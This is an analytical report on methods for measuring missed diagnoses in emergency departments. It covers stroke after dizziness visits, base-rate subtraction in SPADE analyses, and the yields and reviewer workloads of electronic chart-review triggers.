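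That probably overstates the share of strokes that a seven-day window catches. The TIA studies measured time from the TIA, but some dizzy patients wait a day or more before going to hospital, so part of their most dangerous period has already passed. Johns Hopkins Medicine presents data from Kaiser Permanente, a large US health system, in which the stroke rate after "benign dizziness" stayed above the base rate for the first few weeks. Strokes from clots that form in the heart are also less concentrated at the start.

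A 30-day window is therefore better for estimating total harm, provided there is a base rate to subtract. A seven-day window is better when there isn't one, or when a hospital wants a short list of cases that are less likely to be coincidences. Researchers should choose the window before they see the results.

The Johns Hopkins measure counts mild and fatal strokes equally, as long as the patient is admitted to hospital. Kerber, Sharp and Meurer studied adults sent home after emergency visits for dizziness in southern California between 2016 and 2020. They separately counted stroke admissions after which the patient did not go home, as a marker for disability or death. Applying the subtraction only to these strokes would give an excess rate for serious harm, but with fewer events and a wider interval.

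Some coding errors have little effect on the excess rate. One validation study in the developers' submission compared billing codes for ischaemic stroke with patients' charts. The codes identified 86% of the strokes, and 90% of the patients coded as having a stroke had one. If false strokes occur at a steady rate, they appear in both windows and the subtraction removes them. Strokes left out of the codes are a bigger problem, because they lower the excess rate roughly in proportion to the share left out.

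### Discharge diagnosis or presenting complaint

The measure selects patients by the doctor's diagnosis, not the patient's complaint, so it leaves out dizzy patients who went home with a diagnosis of migraine or a stomach infection. One member of the NQF committee made the same point, noting that doctors often code such patients under nausea. Reviewers of charts from four Johns Hopkins hospitals found that when the code was for benign dizziness, the doctor had almost always meant to record that diagnosis, but this only shows that the codes match the doctors' opinions.

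Suppose another 5,000 patients, besides the 20,000 in the worked example, came in with dizziness, went home with some other diagnosis, and had 10 excess strokes. Counting by discharge diagnosis would give 30 excess strokes, or 15 per 10,000 visits, while counting by complaint would give 40, or 16 per 10,000. The rates are almost the same, but counting by discharge diagnosis would leave out a quarter of the excess strokes.

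Counting patients by complaint also protects against changes in coding habits. If doctors began to write "nausea" for their more worrying dizzy patients, the excess rate calculated by diagnosis would fall even though the care hadn't changed. The developers told NQF that, after feedback, they were working on a second version based on the presenting symptom.

Insurance claims often omit the patient's complaint, so a hospital that wanted to group patients by complaint would need its own records, which lack admissions to other hospitals unless someone links them to the claims. Staff also record complaints in different words, and a patient with dizziness, vomiting and a headache may appear under any of the three. The group would also include patients whom doctors correctly diagnosed with something else, such as dehydration, and these patients would dilute the rate. Grouping by diagnosis is simpler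 and usually good enough for tracking one department over time, as long as somebody also checks that the share of visits with that diagnosis stays steady.

### The same patients later, or different patients

The base rate can also come from sources other than the patients' own later rate. *Optimizing measurement of misdiagnosis-related harms using symptom-disease pair analysis of diagnostic error* (Liberman, Wang and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four kinds of comparison, because in both look-forward and look-back designs, researchers can compare a group with itself at another time or with a different group.

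The Johns Hopkins measure compares the same dizzy patients at different times, as the Californian study of dizziness did. The Canadian look-forward study instead compared two groups, matching inner-ear patients to people with other complaints. In a look-back design, researchers can compare stroke patients' visits in the month before the stroke with either their own much earlier visits or other people's visits.

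Comparing patients with themselves removes differences between them in long-term risk of stroke, and Johns Hopkins Medicine argues that this makes further adjustment for patient characteristics unnecessary. But the comparison can't show whether factors such as an infection or a change of medicine make strokes more common in the month after any emergency visit.

Researchers can estimate this with a matched group. Suppose patients of the same age and health as the dizzy patients went home after an emergency visit for a minor injury, and their stroke rate was 7 per 10,000 in the first month and 5 per 10,000 per month later in the year. The extra 2 per 10,000 would be an effect of whatever brings people to hospital. Subtracting it from the dizzy patients' excess of 15 per 10,000 leaves 13.

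The weak point of this approach is the choice of matched group. If doctors also miss strokes in the comparison patients, as they might in people with headaches, the base rate will include missed strokes and the excess will be too small. If the comparison patients are healthier in ways the records don't show, the excess will be too large. The best check is to use both comparisons. If they agree, neither problem is likely to be serious. The size of any gap between them indicates how much the answer depends on the method.

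A look-back study can also estimate the base rate from the trend in visits. Researchers line up patients by the date of their stroke and count their earlier visits for dizziness day by day. Long before the stroke, the daily number should be steady. The day it starts to climb is called the change point, and the excess is the number of visits above the earlier trend from that day until the stroke. For example, if the trend is 10 visits a day and there are 260 visits in the last 14 days, 140 were expected and 120 are excess.

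This method is useful when nobody knows in advance how long a disease goes unrecognised, because the data determine the length of the window. It needs a clear and sudden rise, because with a gradual one, small changes in the assumed trend can move the change point by weeks. It also estimates excess visits, and one patient can make several, so 120 excess visits may represent fewer than 120 missed patients. To calculate a rate per dizzy patient, researchers would also need the total number of dizzy patients sent home.

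Lin and colleagues also estimated excess visits, but they took the background rate from other people. They grouped those people by a score that predicts healthcare needs, and used the group whose range included the hospitalised patients' average score. This is easy to calculate, but it treats a mixed population as if everyone had average health. If emergency visits rise steeply among the sickest people, the background rate for someone of average health is lower than the average rate across the whole population. The method then subtracts too little and overestimates missed diagnoses.

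### The federal tool and its missing base rate

AHRQ's free SPADE Research Tool makes the counting much easier. It came out in December 2025, according to the Illinois hospital association's notice *New AHRQ SPADE Python Tool for diagnostic excellence*. AHRQ emphasises that users don't need access to electronic health records.

The first version has four ready-made analyses, which the agency calls symptom-disease pairs. They cover only two diseases, heart attack and stroke, each analysed in both directions. The look-forward rate is a share of emergency visits, and the look-back rate is a share of admissions. According to Johns Hopkins, the tool also identifies the individual cases behind each rate so a hospital can examine them.

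The tool builds on earlier work on describing the method in a form that a computer can run. *Computable phenotype for diagnostic error* (Hassoon, Ng and colleagues, 2024) lists the information that an analysis needs and matches each item to fields in health records and insurance claims. For dizziness and stroke, a program needs at least the visit dates, the diagnosis codes, whether the patient went home or stayed in hospital, and a way to link one person's visits. To follow patients for a year, it also needs the length of time each person remained in the data.

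Hassoon and colleagues tried the scheme in four case studies at three health systems and found that all the necessary fields were available. When two hospitals report the same measure under a shared scheme, they have at least counted the same things, though their staff may have filled in the fields differently. They call for further tests in places with different data systems.

All four analyses calculate the observed rate but don't subtract the base rate. In the worked example, the tool's look-forward figure would be 20 strokes per 10,000 visits, not the excess of 15. The difference is the base rate, which varies with the patients. Suppose a second group of hospitals treats older people and has an observed rate of 24 per 10,000 and a base rate of 12. Its observed rate is higher than the first group's, but its excess is lower, at 12. Anyone who used the tool's figures to decide where doctors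 were missing more strokes would wrongly choose the second group.

The same problem can affect a single hospital over time. If its dizzy patients are older on average than in earlier years, its observed rate will rise even if its doctors miss no more strokes than before. Johns Hopkins acknowledges that many of the earlier visits the tool finds will be unrelated to the later disease, and says the tool is mainly for research within a hospital or health system. AHRQ's *Resources Related to Diagnostic Safety and Quality* suggests using the tool to explore rates of "potential" delayed or missed diagnoses.

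A hospital can calculate the baseline itself if its claims data cover a full year after each visit and include admissions to other hospitals. For the look-forward rate, it would count first strokes between day 91 and day 360, divide by nine to get a monthly average, and subtract that average as in the worked example. For the look-back rate, it could count the same patients' emergency visits for dizziness between 91 and 360 days before the stroke and divide by nine. If the data don't reach that far, the seven-day rate is safer to report because it will include fewer coincidental strokes.

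## How many of the later events were really missed diagnoses

Dizzy patients have strokes more often in the days after they go home than later in the year. Researchers disagree about how many of those early strokes doctors missed. David Newman-Toker's group at Johns Hopkins, which helped develop SPADE, treats the early excess as harm from misdiagnosis. Kevin Kerber, a neurologist at Ohio State University, and his colleagues argue that missed strokes are rare and that many of the strokes that follow are largely unrelated to the dizziness.

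### The main results on one scale

*Cumulative Incidence of Stroke Disability and Mortality Following Emergency Department Discharge* (Kerber, Sangha and colleagues, 2026) followed 77,315 adults who went home after an emergency visit for dizziness at 13 Kaiser Permanente medical centres in southern California. The study included anyone with dizziness as the main diagnosis or main complaint, and counted only each person's first visit. Within 30 days, 94 patients were admitted with a stroke, or 12 per 10,000. The rate was the same among patients with a dizziness diagnosis alone.

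Of the 94 patients, 33 died or left hospital for another facility or a hospice, which is a rough marker for death or disability. Among 50 patients who went home and had a recorded disability score, 14 could not walk or care for themselves without help. Eleven of the 33 severe strokes were found only through insurance claims from hospitals outside Kaiser.

An earlier, much smaller study by Kerber's group checked each case more closely. In *Stroke Risk after Nonstroke Emergency Department Dizziness Presentations*, Kerber, Zahuranec and colleagues (2014) followed 1,245 people aged 45 or over in one Texas county, and neurologists reviewed the records of every possible stroke. The group excluded 28 patients whose dizziness at the first visit was caused by a stroke. Of the remaining patients, seven had a stroke within 30 days, six of them within two days, and none had one between day 31 and day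 90. About one in nine of the remaining patients had been admitted to hospital at the first visit, so the study didn't only cover people sent home.

The Canadian study described earlier compared patients sent home with an inner-ear diagnosis to patients with renal colic (kidney stone pain). According to Relias Media's *Isolated Dizziness and Vertigo Are Rarely Caused by Stroke*, 76 of the 41,794 inner-ear patients had a stroke, and their 30-day risk was 9.3 times that of the renal colic patients.

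Horberg, Nassery and colleagues applied SPADE to sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in *Rate of sepsis hospitalizations after misdiagnosis in adult emergency department patients*. Newman-Toker, one of the authors, said in ED Management's *SPADE Method Quantifies Potential Harm of Misdiagnosis* (2021) that the group had expected to find patients with a fever whose doctors blamed a virus, as happens with children. Looking back from sepsis admissions, the researchers instead identified adults sent home with confusion or with disturbed fluid and salt levels. Looking forward from 4,549 such visits, they found 26 sepsis admissions within 30 days, compared with about six expected.

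The table shows these results on the same scale as those from the Californian dizziness study by Kim and colleagues and the heart-attack study by Sharp and colleagues.

| Study | Patients followed | Later event | Observed rate per 10,000 in the first month | Excess rate per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, 2011 | 31,159 sent home with dizziness or vertigo | Stroke | 30 | 24 |
| Canadian study | 41,794 sent home with an inner-ear diagnosis | Stroke | 18 | 16 |
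| Kerber and colleagues, 2014 | 1,245 aged 45 or over with dizziness not attributed to stroke | Stroke | 56 | About 47 |
| Kerber and colleagues, 2026 | 77,315 sent home after a dizziness visit | Stroke | 12 | About 6 |
| Kerber and colleagues, 2026 | The same patients | Stroke with death or disability | 4 | About 2 |
| Horberg and colleagues | 4,549 sent home with confusion or a fluid or salt disorder | Sepsis | 57 | 44 |
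| Sharp and colleagues | 325,088 sent home with chest pain or breathlessness | Heart attack | 16 | No base rate subtracted |

Kerber's group did not subtract a base rate in either study, so the excess rates in those rows are estimates from the published counts. For the 2014 study, the base rate comes from strokes after day 90. The 2026 study stopped at 30 days, so its base rate comes from strokes on days 8 to 30. Some patients with missed diagnoses were probably still having strokes then, which would make the base rate too high and the excess too low.

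The Texas rate is the least certain, because it is based on seven strokes and has a 95% confidence interval of 27 to 118 per 10,000. The two large Californian studies differ by more than chance would explain. Their base rates are almost the same, at about 6 per 10,000 a month, but Kim and colleagues found a far higher early peak. Even if doctors had missed all 94 strokes in the 2026 study, its rate of missed strokes would be only half the excess that Kim and colleagues found. Kaiser's doctors may have missed fewer strokes than doctors across California did in 2005, but the studies also drew on different populations and records.

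*Dizziness in the emergency department and risk of stroke* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) pooled 21 studies of dizzy emergency patients and found that 5.5% had a stroke, or 550 per 10,000. This is much higher than the rates in the table, but it can't be compared with them because it counts strokes present at the visit, including the ones doctors recognised. It also depends heavily on how thoroughly researchers looked for strokes. The pooled figure was 240 per 10,000 in studies that relied on diagnosis codes and 2,400 per 10,000 in studies that gave every patient an MRI, though there were only two of these, with 210 patients in total.

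### What the early cluster can establish

Newman-Toker told ED Management that stroke, sepsis and heart attack all follow the same curve, with an early peak and then a steady level. He uses the excess over that level to measure how many patients were harmed by a diagnostic error.

The 2026 study shows the same pattern. Of its 94 strokes, 58 came in the first week and 36 in the remaining 23 days, so the daily number fell from about eight to fewer than two. If the later rate was the background rate, about 47 of the strokes were coincidences and 47 were excess. Allowing for chance variation, the excess could be anywhere from about 32 to 62, or between a third and two thirds of the total.

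Kerber and colleagues say only that at least 10% of the later strokes were unrelated to the dizziness. They base this on the Canadian comparison. If dizzy patients have 9.3 times the stroke risk of renal colic patients, about one in nine of their strokes would have happened anyway. Kerber and colleagues' own data therefore support their case better than the figure they cite.

Part of the gap may come from the choice of renal colic patients, who could be at unusually low risk. *Increased Risk of Vascular Events in Emergency Room Patients Discharged Home* (Lee, Ho and colleagues, 2012) followed 1,118 dizzy patients in Taiwan for three years. After adjustment for age, illnesses and other differences, they had twice the risk of a stroke or heart problem of other emergency patients. Some of that extra risk is the early peak, but if dizzy patients' ordinary risk is anywhere near double, up to two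 in nine of the Canadian strokes would have happened anyway, which is close to the 22% that Kim's figures imply.

Subtraction can therefore show that there were more early strokes than coincidence would produce. This is especially clear in the Texas study, whose patients had six strokes in total in the first two days but only about one a month after day 90.

How the dizziness and the stroke were connected is harder to say. Kerber and colleagues point out that high blood pressure or diabetes could cause dizziness and separately raise the risk of a stroke. In that case, the stroke would not have begun at the first visit, so nobody could have missed it. But these are long-term illnesses, so they can't explain a peak that lasts two days.

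A sudden illness could explain such a peak. Four of the six Texas patients with very early strokes had gone home with an additional diagnosis of dehydration, high blood sugar or dangerously high blood pressure. One was a 49-year-old with a blood pressure of 209/93 who had a stroke two days later. The high pressure may have caused the dizziness and then the stroke. But strokes often raise both blood pressure and blood sugar, so one may already have been under way, and the timing would be the same in either case.

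The sepsis study has a similar weakness. Its comparison group was people with bruises and other minor injuries, who had fewer sepsis admissions and no spike in the first week. But the patients with possible missed sepsis were older and had more illnesses, and a frail, confused person can catch a new infection within days of going home. Equally frail patients sent home with some other problem would be a fairer comparison. If they had no early spike, new infections would be a less likely explanation for the spike among the patients with possible missed sepsis.

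### What the location of the stroke can establish

Most missed strokes should be at the back of the brain, in the cerebellum or brainstem. In the 2026 study, most of the later strokes were elsewhere, though its abstract and its table give different numbers.

According to the abstract, 55 of the 94 strokes (59%) were towards the front of the brain. The table and the main text give 52 (55%), with 38 (40%) at the back, six with no visible damage and two without an available image. The table's figure is probably right, because its separate counts for patients with and without disability also add up to 52. The "55" in the abstract may be the percentage copied as a count. The table's categories add up to 98, not 94, so a few patients probably had damage in both places.

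Kerber and colleagues conclude that a large proportion of these patients did not have a missed stroke in the cerebellum or brainstem. That is reasonable for the 52 patients whose strokes were at the front of the brain, but 38 strokes at the back are more than coincidence would produce. In the Medicare data described earlier, about 23% of the late strokes after a dizziness visit were at the back of the brain. If all 52 strokes at the front were coincidences, we would expect about 15 coincidental strokes at the back. That leaves about 23 more than expected, a quarter of the total.

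This is a low estimate because it assumes that no stroke at the front was connected with the dizziness. In the Medicare data, strokes at the front made up about 30% of the excess. If the same was true at Kaiser, about 37 of the later strokes were excess, which is within the range estimated from the timing. The comparison is approximate because the Medicare records classify strokes by artery, while the Kaiser neurologists classified them by position in the skull.

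A stroke at the front of the brain can follow a missed warning event at the back. In the Texas study, only two of the six strokes in the first two days were in the cerebellum or brainstem, although the timing makes it very unlikely that any of the six was a coincidence. Kerber and colleagues suggested that a lack of blood at the front of the brain had caused the dizziness, or that two separate events had the same source. For example, a diseased heart might send a small clot to the back of the brain, causing dizziness, and a larger one to the front the next day. A doctor who recognised the first event might have prevented the second, even though its location would suggest that it was unrelated to the dizziness.

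Such warnings are easy to overlook. *Diagnosing Stroke in Acute Dizziness and Vertigo* (Saber Tehrani, Kattah and colleagues, 2018), a review co-written by Kerber and Newman-Toker, cites a population study of TIAs at the back of the brain that caused a single symptom. 90% went unrecognised at the first medical contact, and about half of them had caused only vertigo.

The type of stroke gives Kerber's side firmer support. In the 2026 study, 21 of the 94 strokes (22%) were bleeds, but at least 90% of strokes that cause dizziness come from blocked arteries. Saber Tehrani and colleagues cite a series of 595 bleeds within the brain, only 13 of which began with dizziness or vertigo. So most of the 21 bleeds had probably not started when the patients first went to hospital.

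### Why a low later risk doesn't mean few missed strokes

In 2014, Kerber and colleagues reasoned that if many dizzy patients had unrecognised strokes, their later stroke risk would be close to that of patients with a known stroke or TIA. Between 4% and 18.5% of patients with a known stroke or TIA have a stroke within the next 90 days. The risk for the dizzy patients in Texas was 0.56%, so the great majority must have been dizzy for some other reason.

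That conclusion is sound, but it is about dizzy patients as a whole, not about how often doctors miss a stroke when there is one. A review for AHRQ roughly estimated that up to 40% of patients whose stroke causes dizziness are initially misdiagnosed. Kerber and colleagues call the approach behind this estimate a misleading guide to priorities, because it starts from people with strokes and leaves out the far larger number of dizzy people at risk.

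Both figures can be right. Suppose that 400 of 10,000 dizzy patients have a stroke or TIA, and doctors miss 40% of them, or 160. If 4% of the missed patients are admitted for a stroke in the next month, there will be about six excess admissions, roughly the rate in the 2026 study. If doctors instead miss only 10%, or 40 patients, but 16% of those are admitted for a stroke, there will again be about six. Later admissions alone therefore can't distinguish many mild missed strokes from a few dangerous ones. To do that, researchers would have to examine dizzy patients thoroughly at the first visit, whatever the doctor's diagnosis.

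The difference affects whether a better test would be worthwhile. Kerber and colleagues consider a test that detects 98% of strokes and correctly clears 99% of people without one. They calculate that it would give 25 false alarms for every true positive, counting only strokes that later lead to death or disability as true positives. If all 94 later strokes counted, the ratio would be about eight to one.

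A test at the first visit would also detect strokes that never led to another admission. If 160 of 10,000 patients had missed strokes, the test would find 157 and give about 98 false alarms. If 40 did, it would find 39 and give about 100 false alarms. So the case for the test depends mostly on the number of missed strokes, which the follow-up studies don't measure.

### From a rare event to a national total

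A single doctor could hardly notice an excess of six strokes per 10,000 visits. A doctor who sent home 100 dizzy patients a year would see one excess stroke about every 16 years.

The national number is large because dizziness is common. Saber Tehrani and colleagues estimate that there are 4.4 million US emergency visits for dizziness a year and that nearly 20% of the patients are admitted, so about 3.5 million go home. The table shows what the national numbers would be if the rates from the two large Californian studies applied across the country.

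| Rate applied to 3.5 million visits | Per 10,000 | Strokes per year |
|---|---|---|
| Excess strokes with death or disability, 2026 study | 2 | About 700 |
| All excess strokes, 2026 study | 6 | About 2,100 |
| All observed strokes, 2026 study | 12 | About 4,200 |
| All excess strokes, Kim and colleagues | 24 | About 8,400 |

These totals are well below the estimates in the 2018 review. The review suggests that emergency departments initially miss perhaps 45,000 to 75,000 strokes a year in dizzy patients, and that 15,000 to 25,000 of those patients suffer serious and potentially preventable harm. The number of missed strokes is compatible with the follow-up studies, because most missed strokes don't lead to another admission within a month. The estimate of harm is harder to reconcile with them, because even 15,000 harmed patients would be about 43 per 10,000 sent home. Of the stroke studies,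 only the small Texas one found an excess that high, and it left out everyone under 45.

A count of later stroke admissions would leave out some harm. A patient may miss clot-dissolving treatment and be left disabled by the first stroke, or have another stroke after the 30 days. For the estimate to be right, these cases would have to outnumber the excess admissions, at least at the rates in the large studies, and the estimate may instead be too high.

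Estimates of harm also cover different groups of patients. Johns Hopkins' *Transforming Diagnosis of Acute Dizziness in the ED* (2024) says that misdiagnosed stroke seriously harms roughly 100,000 Americans a year, but that figure includes strokes with any symptom. For heart attacks, Sharp and colleagues estimate about 10,000 potentially preventable harms a year. They add that the low rate per visit may make the number of harms hard to reduce.

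A low rate also makes improvements hard to prove. Kerber and colleagues calculate that a trial would need more than 200,000 dizziness visits to detect a 50% fall in strokes that cause death or disability. They call a 50% fall a robust effect, but better diagnosis may not be able to achieve that much. If about half of the later strokes are coincidences, a 50% fall would happen only if doctors recognised every stroke they now miss and treatment prevented all the resulting harm.

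One way round this is to test only the patients most likely to have a stroke. These patients have new dizziness with no obvious medical cause, symptoms that don't fit the common positional type of vertigo, and either abnormal eye movements or new trouble with balance. Scans show a stroke in about 10% of them, so even a test with 90% sensitivity and specificity would give only one false alarm for each stroke it found. But emergency doctors may already be catching most strokes in this group, so Kerber and colleagues suggest that treating high blood pressure and other risks in most dizzy patients might prevent more strokes than better diagnosis would. Oostema's *Spin Control* (2025) is an editorial in the same journal on rethinking how emergency departments evaluate dizziness.

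Treating everyone's risk factors would also prevent some of the coincidental strokes, which better diagnosis at the first visit can't do. So if both the early peak and the later rate fell, better prevention would be a more likely explanation than better diagnosis.

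## Flagging single cases with electronic triggers

Someone has to read a patient's chart to learn what went wrong, but a department with 80,000 visits a year can't read them all. An electronic trigger flags only certain charts for review, such as those of patients who had an unplanned admission a few days after going home.

In most flagged cases, reviewers find no missed opportunity. The share in which they do find one, called the positive predictive value or yield, ranges from 2.6% to 48% in recent studies. Some of that variation comes from the triggers and some from how reviewers read the charts.

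### Writing the rule

Enayati, Sir and colleagues proposed three main triggers in *Monitoring Diagnostic Safety Risks in Emergency Departments* (2021), after a review of earlier research, a survey of medical directors and a consensus exercise. The table lists the triggers, along with the cases a hospital would want to exclude.

| Trigger | Index visit | Outcome event | Cases to exclude |
|---|---|---|---|
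| Unplanned return | An emergency visit after which the patient went home | An unscheduled return that ends in admission within 7 to 10 days | Returns that the doctor arranged in advance |
| Transfer to intensive care | An emergency visit that led to a bed on an ordinary ward | A move to intensive care within 6, 12 or 24 hours | Planned moves, such as after an operation |
| Death | Any emergency visit | Death in the department or within 24 hours of admission | Patients in palliative care, and those who arrived dead or during resuscitation |

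The transfer trigger can find patients who never went home, whom symptom-disease pair analysis leaves out.

Enayati and colleagues also list backup triggers in case these perform badly. One flags patients who move from a medical to a surgical team within 48 hours. *Identification of diagnostic discrepancies as a quality assurance measure in emergency medicine* tests another approach, which compares the emergency department's diagnosis with the later one.

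To run the return trigger, a programmer lists every emergency visit after which the patient went home and looks for the same patient's next arrival. A visit stays on the list if the patient came back within the time limit and the hospital admitted them. The time limit should be measured from when the patient leaves, because some people spend most of a day in the department.

Planned returns are harder to remove. A doctor may ask a patient to come back in the morning for a scan or another dose of antibiotics. If the record marks the second visit as scheduled, the program can drop it. But often the plan appears only in the doctor's typed notes, so the reviewer has to remove the case by hand. The rule shouldn't exclude patients whose doctor told them to return if they got worse, since doctors give that advice to nearly everyone, including patients they have misdiagnosed.

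Errors in the data also produce false leads. *Screening for Missed Opportunities for Diagnosis in the ED Using eTriggers* (Marks, Gibney and colleagues, 2026) sampled 300 flagged cases from nine hospitals in one US health system. Nine were duplicates, and three were transfers to intensive care that did not meet the trigger's definition. The researchers also limited the transfer trigger to cases from 2024 onwards, because intensive care had been coded less reliably before then. A trial run helps to catch such problems. *Epidemiology of diagnostic errors in pediatric emergency departments using electronic triggers* (Mahajan, White and colleagues, 2025) tested its triggers on one month of records from each of five US pediatric emergency departments and refined them before searching all the records from 2019.

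The time limit involves the same compromise as the observation window for a rate. Marks and colleagues used 72 hours for returns, while Mahajan and colleagues used 10 days. The longer limit allows more time for patients with slower diseases to return, and the missed diagnoses in the children's departments included five bone infections and several tumours.

### Reading the flagged charts

Reviewers in most of these studies used a questionnaire called the Revised Safer Dx Instrument. It covers five parts of the diagnostic process: the patient encounter, tests, follow-up of results, referrals, and patient-related factors (AHRQ, *Revised Safer Diagnosis (Safer Dx) Instrument*, 2022).

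In the five children's departments, reviewers rated 13 statements from 1 to 7. They classified each case by the last statement, an overall judgement, and used the first 12 only to direct their attention to particular steps. A score of 5 or more on the last statement meant a probable missed opportunity, and a score below 4 meant none. If the score was 4, a second physician read the chart and the two tried to agree.

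Suppose a doctor diagnoses a child with constipation and sends them home, and the child returns two days later with appendicitis. The reviewer would check whether the doctor asked where the pain was, examined the abdomen and considered appendicitis. If the notes describe a soft abdomen and a child who was eating normally, the score should be low, even though the diagnosis was probably wrong. The score should be high if the notes record tenderness on the lower right side and nobody ordered a scan or arranged to see the child again.

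The reviewer already knows about the appendicitis, so hindsight bias is a risk. AHRQ advises reviewers to judge the process rather than the outcome, and recommends that several people review and discuss each case.

Most of the evidence that the questionnaire works comes from its original version. Researchers tested it on 389 primary care charts, including 129 in which earlier reviewers had found an error. Using it, they identified 71% of those errors and found no error in 90% of the other charts. As of January 2022, nobody had published a validation of the revised version.

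A specificity of 90% would be too low for most triggers. If 50 of 1,000 flagged charts contained a missed opportunity, reviewers with the accuracy of the original test would find about 36 of them and wrongly count 95 others, so most of the errors they reported would be false. The reviewers in the children's departments must have been much more reluctant to call something an error, because false alarms at that rate would alone have produced a yield of nearly 10%.

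Physicians also disagree about which cases are missed opportunities. In the study by Marks and colleagues, two emergency physicians independently reviewed each of the 288 usable cases. They agreed on 82% and disagreed on about 52 cases. After discussion, and sometimes another physician's vote, the team counted 39 missed opportunities. Because there were more disputed cases than confirmed ones, a different group of physicians could have found a noticeably different yield.

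### Yields from 2.6% to 48%

*Use of e-triggers to identify diagnostic errors in the paediatric ED* (Lam, Dominguez and colleagues, 2022) looked at unplanned admissions to a Colorado children's hospital within 14 days of an emergency visit. *Identifying diagnostic errors in the emergency department using trigger-based strategies* (Mahajan, Bellolio and colleagues, 2025) applied the three main triggers to adults and children at a single US academic department. *Machine Learning to Enhance Electronic Detection of Diagnostic Errors* (Zimolzak, Wei and colleagues, 2024) used two much narrower rules on the records of US military veterans.

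| Setting | Trigger | Flagged cases assessed | Missed opportunities | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five children's departments | Admission on return within 10 days, intensive care within 24 hours, or death within 24 hours | 2,937 | 76 | 2.6% |
| One children's hospital | Unplanned admission within 14 days | 1,915 | 92 | 4.8% |
| One department, adults and children | Admission on return within 7 to 10 days, intensive care within 24 hours, or death within 24 hours | 462 | 32 | 6.9% |
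| Nine hospitals, mostly older adults | Admission on return within 72 hours | 191 | 21 | 11.0% |
| Nine hospitals, mostly older adults | Intensive care within 24 hours | 97 | 18 | 18.6% |
| Veterans | Abdominal pain and abnormal temperature, then admission within 10 days | 104 | 31 | 30% |
| Veterans | Dizziness and risk factors for stroke, then admission for stroke or TIA within 30 days | 82 | 39 | 48% |

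A trigger's yield can vary widely from place to place. Transfers to intensive care yielded 1.9% in the five children's departments, 8.9% in the single mixed department and 18.6% in the nine hospitals. The death trigger yielded 6.9% in the mixed department but nothing among 112 children, perhaps because so many of the children had come in with severe injuries or in cardiac arrest, which left little to misdiagnose.

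Part of the difference comes from how the charts were reviewed. In the five children's departments, one physician quickly screened each flagged chart and set aside 95% of them as very unlikely to contain an error. Half of the remaining 151 contained one. After the quick screen, 24% of the charts at the Colorado hospital and 40% in the mixed department went on to full review. Marks and colleagues skipped the quick screen and fully reviewed every chart. The yield rises in the same order, from 2.6% in the children's departments to 4.8% at the Colorado hospital, 6.9% in the mixed department and 13.5% for the nine hospitals' two triggers combined.

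Children and older adults have different diseases, so screening can't explain the whole pattern. But quick screening probably discards some real errors, as Mahajan and colleagues acknowledge in the children's study. They had expected to find 182 missed opportunities, more than twice as many as they did, and the yield at the five sites ranged from 0.6% to 4.4%. Doctors at one children's hospital probably didn't miss seven times as many diagnoses as those at another. Some reviewers may have been more reluctant to find fault.

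Triggers with a low yield can still find errors that would otherwise go unreported. Only six of the 92 errors at the Colorado hospital had reached its incident reporting system or the emergency department's case review team. In the five children's departments, hospital quality assurance had helped discover only one of the 76 errors. In 23 of those 76 cases, the doctor had written down the right diagnosis as a possibility at the first visit.

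### Why narrow rules yield more and find fewer kinds of error

A return visit can have many innocent explanations. A child's cold may have turned into bronchiolitis, or the second illness may have nothing to do with the first. Each condition added to a rule rules out some of these explanations. The dizziness rule requires dizziness, risk factors for stroke, and then a stroke or TIA within 30 days, which leaves few explanations besides a missed diagnosis or coincidence.

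Its yield of 48% is close to the share at Kaiser, where the timing of strokes after dizziness visits suggested that about 47 of 94 were excess. The two figures measure different things in different patients, so the match may be partly luck. But it makes it more likely that the early peak in strokes is related to missed diagnoses.

A narrow rule, however, finds only the error its designers had in mind. The return trigger in the children's departments found 60 missed opportunities involving more than 20 conditions. These included appendicitis, pneumonia, kidney infections, pancreatitis and a blood clot in the nose, which a rule for dizziness and stroke would not have found.

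Suppose a hospital has 1,000 unplanned returns, 11% of which involve a missed opportunity, and 20 of the returns also meet a narrow rule, under which the share is 48%. Reviewers who read only those 20 cases would find about 10 of the 110 missed opportunities. The hospital can also have them read a random sample of the rest. If the same mistake keeps appearing in the sample, the hospital can write a new narrow rule for it.

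*Leveraging artificial intelligence to reduce diagnostic errors in emergency medicine* proposes automating part of this. A language model would first extract the diagnoses from the notes. A filter based on a list of symptom-disease pairs would then remove patients whose earlier symptoms couldn't plausibly have come from the later disease, and further AI tools would examine the remaining cases. The filter would save a lot of reading, but it depends on a good list. A filter based on the sepsis researchers' expectations, for example, would have dropped the confused patients they found.

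### The cost of each missed opportunity found

The reviewers in the nine hospitals timed themselves on some of the charts and took a median of five minutes per chart. At a yield of 11%, they had to read about nine charts, or for about 45 minutes, to find one missed opportunity. In general, the review time per missed opportunity found is the time per chart divided by the yield.

| Yield | Charts read per missed opportunity | Time at 5 minutes a chart |
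|---|---|---|
| 2.6% | 38 | 3 hours 12 minutes |
| 5.4% | 19 | 1 hour 33 minutes |
| 11.0% | 9 | 45 minutes |
| 18.6% | 5 | 27 minutes |
| 48% | 2 | 10 minutes |

These figures are for a single reader. Having two physicians read every chart, as Marks and colleagues did, doubles the time to about an hour and a half at a yield of 11%. Settling disagreements takes more time, as does finding out why the diagnosis was missed, which often means talking to the people involved. In a third of the cases from the children's departments, reviewers couldn't identify any contributing factor from the chart.

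The mixed department had 5,791 flagged cases in 20 months. One physician would need about 480 hours to read them all at five minutes each, or 24 hours a month, which is a large but possible workload.

A quick screen reduces the time reviewers spend per error found. If the screen takes one minute, and 24% of the charts go on to a five-minute review as in Colorado, the average is about 2.2 minutes a chart. At Colorado's yield of 4.8%, that is about 45 minutes per error found, compared with 104 minutes if every chart took five. The saving is smaller if the screen excludes charts with real errors, because reviewing every chart in full would have found more errors in the same time.

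### Errors in the charts that nobody flagged

The yield is based only on flagged cases, so it doesn't show how many errors the trigger missed because the patient recovered, went to another hospital or came back after the time limit. Estimating that number requires reading some of the unflagged charts.

In the single-department study, Mahajan and colleagues looked at 251 unflagged cases. A preliminary review cleared 217, and detailed reviews of the other 34 found no errors. The study reports this as a negative predictive value of 100%.

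Even with no errors found in 251 unflagged charts, up to about 1.2% of the other 118,000 could still contain one. At that rate, the chance of drawing 251 charts without an error would be 0.988²⁵¹, or about 5%, which statisticians usually treat as the cutoff for ruling out a rate. Dividing three by the number of charts is a quick way to get the same limit (3 ÷ 251 is about 1.2%).

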